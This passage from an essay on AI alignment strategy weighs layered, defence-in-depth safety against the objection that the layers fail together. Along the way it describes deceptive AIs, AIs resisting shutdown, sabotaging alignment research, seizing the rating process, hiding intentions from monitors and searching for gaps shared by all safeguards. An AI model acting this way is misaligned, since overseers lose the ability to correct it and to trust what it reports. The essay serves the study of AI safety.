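Millidge now describes something like this gap as the remaining work. In another comment he wrote that he would rather have a being with the morality of Claude Opus rule the world than a randomly chosen human. He thinks the morality people have reasoned out and written down is better than their instincts, which let them live comfortably with slavery for most of history. But someone still has to turn that verbal morality into values the model "feels viscerally", and he doesn't claim to know how.

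### Controlling what a model learns from

One possible way to align near-term AI is to choose its training data. In *Alignment in the Age of Synthetic Data* (2024), Millidge predicted that developers would train models more and more on text written by other models, which would give them control over a model's entire "life experience". They could leave out dangerous knowledge and bad behaviour, so that a jailbreak could not bring them out, and add examples of the right values in a wide range of situations. They could also give the model a slightly false picture of the world, including fake loopholes, and watch whether it tried to exploit them.

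This is in tension with his argument from the year before, that a model understands human values because it has read so much of what people have written, good and bad. The sheltered model he described in 2024 couldn't even represent values that its makers hadn't chosen. It is hard to see how a model that had never encountered cruelty would recognise a new form of it.

Results so far are mixed. Some researchers have added documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining data and reported large falls in misaligned behaviour. One sceptic objected that a story about a well-behaved AI could equally be about a scheming AI that hasn't acted yet. The reply was that much of the added text was factual and technical, which makes that reading less likely.

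OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a less encouraging result. During midtraining, which comes between pretraining and the final stage of training, OpenAI gave one version of a model documents about aligned AI and another version documents about misaligned AI. The two differed on tests close to the training documents, but the difference disappeared on more realistic tests of chat and of agents carrying out tasks. OpenAI presents these as early results and hopes that other versions of the method will do better. The results are compatible with the idea that pretraining supplies moral concepts, but they suggest that reading about good behaviour may not be enough, and that rewarding it, as in the health experiment, may matter more.

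Synthetic data may also be harder to control than Millidge expected. Qureshi warns that if the model generating the data is misaligned, removing its visibly bad outputs may not be enough. Unwanted traits could survive in subtler patterns and stay hidden until something triggers them. Developers could then miss some of what a model learns from the data, even if they know its source.

### Correcting a model that improves itself

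Millidge's 2023 argument assumed that AI systems would not suddenly change through self-improvement. He considered what would happen if they did in *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems produce ever more capable successors. He agreed with the pessimists that giving an AI exactly the right values at the start and hoping they survive would almost certainly fail. But he thought they had overlooked the better option of correcting the AI's alignment as it improves. Engineers similarly correct a spacecraft's course on the way to Mars, because they could not hit the planet just by choosing the perfect launch angle.

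Applied to AI, this means measuring how far a model has moved from its target after each round of improvement and pushing it back. Evaluations and interpretability tools would measure the drift, and retraining or direct changes to the network would correct it. Delay can make a controllable system uncontrollable, so he suggested pausing the AI between rounds while people check it. He thought models such as Claude might already be good enough to start from.

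A made-up example shows the appeal of correcting a model after every round. If each round multiplies the model's deviation from its target by 1.5, a deviation of 1 unit grows to about 58 after ten rounds. If developers remove half of the deviation at the end of each round, the deviation instead shrinks to about 0.06. But if their tests always read 1 unit too low and they remove half of what the tests show, the true deviation settles at 2 units. If the error in the tests grows, so does the deviation.

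One reply on LessWrong made the same point about measurement. If developers could reliably measure how far a model was from its target, they could train it directly to that target and wouldn't need control theory. If they can't, feedback won't give them a way to measure it. This is probably the most serious objection. Other readers doubted that an AI's values change smoothly enough for this kind of control, since past trends could become misleading once the AI crosses a capability threshold.

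Another reader thought Millidge had misdescribed the pessimists as fearing that a small error will grow from one generation to the next. According to this reader, they fear that the first AI already has the wrong goals and cooperates only because it is too weak to do otherwise. Every round of correction would then appear to work until the AI was strong enough to resist.

In his comment on Nardo's post, Millidge hoped that layers of protection would stop near-term systems from improving themselves uncontrollably. In this proposal he went further and asked how people might supervise such self-improvement if it happens. He still wanted to use many methods at once, with varied sensors covering as many independent kinds of misalignment as possible. The variety helps only to the extent that the sensors don't all miss the same thing.

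## Whether combined methods fail together

John Wentworth objected to Nardo's post because he thought most alignment ideas fail in roughly the same cases and for roughly the same reasons, since most plans fail to solve the same hard problems. If he is right, twenty methods may protect people little better than one. That would weaken the case for Nardo's assemblages and Millidge's stacked defences equally.

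### The problems that most plans share

Wentworth pointed to section B.2 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AGI to be lethal. The section is mostly about the gap between what developers reward and what an AI ends up wanting. Yudkowsky's main example is evolution, which selected humans purely for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception. Training an AI on a precise target may likewise give it goals that match the target only during training. Developers also have no general way to put a particular goal into a network. They have no general way to confirm that the goal is there either, because a deceptive AI can behave exactly like one that shares their aims.

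Besides learning the raters' mistakes, a powerful AI could get high ratings by deceiving the raters or seizing control of the rating process. Yudkowsky also expects abilities to carry over to new situations further than good goals do, because experience corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its bad goals (Millidge argued the opposite in 2024). And an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead".

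Nardo's four-method example shows how such problems could defeat several layers at once. Boxing depends on someone being able to read the AI's messages without being manipulated. The score depends on people to supply a measure of human values. Interpretability depends on someone being able to tell from a diagram whether the AI's reasoning is safe. An AI that is good at misleading people weakens all three. Quantilization doesn't need anyone to judge each action, so its failures should overlap less with those of the other methods.

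DragonGod replied that if any strategy works, designers can include it in the assemblage, which will then work too. This relies on the conjecture that a combination keeps the guarantees of its parts. Even if the conjecture is true, DragonGod concedes a lot, because if one method handles the hard problems and the other nineteen don't, success depends almost entirely on that method, and researchers should be looking for it.

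Another defender of hodge-podge work has questioned whether the hard problems are as fatal as Wentworth thinks. The theoretical objections to a method usually concern the worst case, and nobody has turned them into proofs that the method can't work. Similarly, the travelling salesman problem is hard in general but has fast solutions for some restricted classes of route. On this view, researchers should keep improving imperfect methods until they can make an AI safe enough to help with alignment research, a much less demanding goal than aligning a superintelligence. But people would have to trust the AI's research, and a weakness shared by the methods could lead them to trust an AI that sabotages it.

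### Problems that testing does not reveal

Wentworth had argued earlier in 2022, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, that researchers who want to reduce the risk from AI should concentrate on the hard cases, where iterative design doesn't work. In most fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. If that works for AI, he reasoned, people will probably survive anyway.

One such case is a process that hides problems. If an executive pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard, the developers can earn the money by making the software fail silently. Wentworth thought RLHF hides problems in the same way, because it rewards an AI for whatever looks good to a person. It fixes some problems, but the ones that remain are harder to see. He thought this could happen even with weak models, since it requires only that people consistently overlook some mistakes.

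People may also not know what to test for. In Wentworth's example, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works perfectly. Nobody asks whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, so no test reveals that it could. Leaded petrol is a similar case from real life. It made engines run more smoothly, and its harm became clear only after decades of widespread use. Asking a second AI for advice doesn't necessarily help. If two advisers disagree about a strange powder, a medieval lord who has never heard of gunpowder can't tell which of them is right without setting fire to it.

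This is a serious problem for Nardo's plan, which relies on experiments to decide which assemblages are reliable. If researchers choose all twenty layers with the same tests, the layers may all share the weaknesses those tests miss. Wentworth's advice to ignore the easier cases is less convincing, because iteration works only if somebody does it, and a company in a hurry could fail to fix problems it knows about. Building and testing layers would make that less likely.

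### Whether twenty partial designs make a working one

Charlie Steiner objected to the Swiss cheese model itself, which starts with a system that works and adds protection against accidents. In his view, a misaligned AI isn't a friendly AI that had an accident, so preventing every accident won't make it friendly.

He compared Nardo's strategy to combining the features of twenty fusion reactors that don't work. A feature may help only in the design it came from. Some features were always bad ideas, and others conflict, as when one draws on outside resources and another seals the reactor off. Even helpful combinations could go unnoticed, because they work only at settings that someone has to calculate from an understanding of fusion.

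DragonGod answered that Steiner had assumed an AI must have the right goals to be safe, whereas Nardo's strategy is best suited to limiting the damage if the AI's goals are wrong. This is a good answer for containment, which doesn't have to correct the AI's goals. But people also want useful work from the AI, and an AI with bad goals might do that work badly on purpose. Containment also doesn't address Steiner's point about conflicting parts.

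*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, supports part of Steiner's criticism. It describes the Swiss cheese model as an older idea in which failures are random, and attributes risk to how a system's parts and the organisation around them fit together. Designers who accept this would decide where protections matter most before adding any.

Chris Leong's objection, that rare failures become nearly certain if a system runs for long enough, depends on how the failure rate changes over time. Suppose an AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. Over ten years, the risk is about 31%. DragonGod replied with the guarantee conjecture again, which at best means that extra layers don't raise the daily risk. An independent layer that stopped nine in ten failures would cut the ten-year risk to under 4%. Even without that layer, if developers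 learned from near misses and halved the daily risk every year, the total risk would never exceed about 7%, however long the AI ran. Leong's objection holds if the failure rate stays fixed, or if all the layers miss the same rare event.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

The more methods are combined, the more it matters whether their failures are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated.

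Real methods are probably somewhere in between, and even a modest shared cause of failure makes a large difference. Suppose each layer fails in 10% of cases overall. In 5% of cases, something defeats every layer, such as an AI that can fool all the people involved. In the other 95%, the layers fail independently. A second layer then cuts the risk from 10% to about 5.3%, and a third cuts it to just over 5.0%. More layers like these can't bring it below 5%, so at that point a method that deals with the shared cause would reduce the risk more than any number of them.

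Dung and Mai then asked which methods share causes of failure. They judged seven techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail:

- Safety costs more than developers will pay.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models become deceptive early in training.
- AI systems collude.
- Developers or others create the conditions for emergent misalignment, as in the insecure-code experiment.
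- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations.

Their table gives these verdicts:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People rate a model's answers | Capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard judging, bad generalisation |
| RLAIF | An AI rates the answers against written principles | The same five, and collusion |
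| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard judging, bad generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | Early deception, bad generalisation |
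| Scientist AI | A proposed AI explains and predicts without pursuing goals | Cost; capability jumps and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a better AI on the results | Cost, bad generalisation |

Wentworth's complaint applies well to RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, the methods at the top of the table. They need few extra resources and are easy to combine with current training, but they have nearly the same weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, bad generalisation, so Dung and Mai want more research on using them together. But the conclusion that debate can expose a deceptive AI rests on formal results about honest debaters, and nobody yet knows whether debate works well enough in practice.

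These verdicts are the judgements of two researchers, Dung and Mai, who call their analysis exploratory. Their text and table also disagree in places. In the table, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. That would give it four weaknesses instead of two, which matters because they recommend it partly for having so few. In the text, they also count capability jumps as a failure condition for Scientist AI, which they leave unclear in the table, and in one passage they treat representation engineering as not prone to bad generalisation, which doesn't match the table.

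Two methods that share a weakness also won't necessarily fail on the same occasion. Dung and Mai list a condition whenever it gives a method a non-negligible chance of failing, so two methods with the same entry might each fail rarely and at different times. They also left out monitoring and other external controls, which they thought were promising because those work so differently. Of the four methods in Nardo's example, only interpretability closely resembles a method in the table. The results are therefore evidence against a stack of similar training methods, but much weaker evidence against one that also includes a box and an impact penalty.

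### Mistakes that separate systems share

In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write versions of the same program. They found that the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This was evidence against software engineers' earlier hope that programs written by separate teams would fail separately. Some inputs are hard, so programmers can get the same ones wrong without ever talking to each other.

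Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those with different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared models from different developers and also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

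Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. It still makes one model a less reliable check on another. Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks an answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

The overlap also appears outside exam questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) found a similar overlap in safeguards. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of harmful cases, and 5.2% of cases were missed by both. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 1.1%.

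How much shared errors matter depends on how designers combine the models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. If a safety system lets any one of 15 checkers stop an action, instead of taking a vote, a harmful action gets through only when all of them miss it. But any one checker can also stop harmless work, and these false alarms become more frequent as checkers are added, which is another case of Nardo's trade-off between safety and competence.

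Most of these studies measure mistakes on questions and forecasts, so we can't infer from them how often a box and an interpretability tool would fail together. They do show that using models from different companies is a poor substitute for using different kinds of protection.

### Layering as accepted practice

Nardo's basic strategy is now close to standard. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls defence in depth the prevailing framework, on the grounds that no single safeguard has proved sufficient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends it and notes that several developers refer to it in their safety frameworks. According to Dung and Mai, OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind uses it in planning against misuse.

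Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay giving its author's personal view, describes a plan close to what Nardo and Millidge had in mind. Developers would use many "largely-independent" methods to check a model for misalignment at several points during training. If they found signs of it, they would look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. They would also keep monitoring the model after release. The author expects half a dozen good defences to be enough for early AGI at about the level of human experts. Like the defender of hodge-podge work who answered Wentworth, the author hopes such systems could then do much of the research needed to align stronger ones.

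"Towards Hodge-podge Alignment" acknowledges the danger of retraining and retesting a model until it passes, which also worried Millidge. Its author thinks developers with a full set of excellent tests might repeat this thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three tests, a handful of repetitions could be too many.

As a hypothetical example, if six independent tests each missed 20% of misaligned models, about one misaligned model in 16,000 would pass all six, compared with one in 25 for two tests. But if 1% of misaligned models could evade every test for the same reason, adding tests could never bring the rate below one in 100.

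The essay also points out that researchers had found essentially no naturally misaligned models that would clearly have escaped thorough testing. That is mildly reassuring, but if a model had evaded every test, researchers probably wouldn't know it was misaligned.

Wide adoption is therefore weak evidence that layering is enough. Developers adopted it because their individual methods were unreliable, which is a good reason to combine methods but doesn't show how well the combination works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the layers as independent, which is the assumption in dispute, and says there is limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real use. Bengio reported in November 2025 that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past developers' safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time,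 so a defence that stops most attempts can still fail against someone who keeps trying.

### A system that looks for the gaps

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains defence in depth with the example of vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together prevent many infections that each alone would miss. But unlike a virus, a capable AI might plan its way around a safeguard. This is probably the strongest objection to combining methods, because it applies even if the layers are independent.

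If ten independent layers each miss one harmful action in ten, only one in ten billion gets past them all. A harmful action taken by accident would almost certainly be caught. But an AI that could privately test ten billion different harmful actions against accurate copies of the layers would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one that gets through. It would need far fewer tests if it found a weakness that all the layers shared.

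As Millidge argued about boxed AIs, an AI that doesn't know what defences it faces probably gets only one real attempt to get past them. Developers can therefore make finding a way through harder by keeping some defences secret from the AI and treating even a single alarm as serious. Anthropic's essay argues that an early AGI would also have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and internal representations, and tell real opportunities from many fake ones. That would be very difficult for an AI that isn't much smarter than the people checking it.

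The essay predicts that this advantage will shrink once AI systems reason about safety much better than people do, roughly the point at which Millidge also stopped trusting layered defences. Until then, developers can look for gaps that the defences share by asking researchers who know every defence to build a misaligned model that gets past them all. If the researchers succeed, developers have a gap to fix, but a failed attempt shows only that this team could not find one, and a more capable AI still might.
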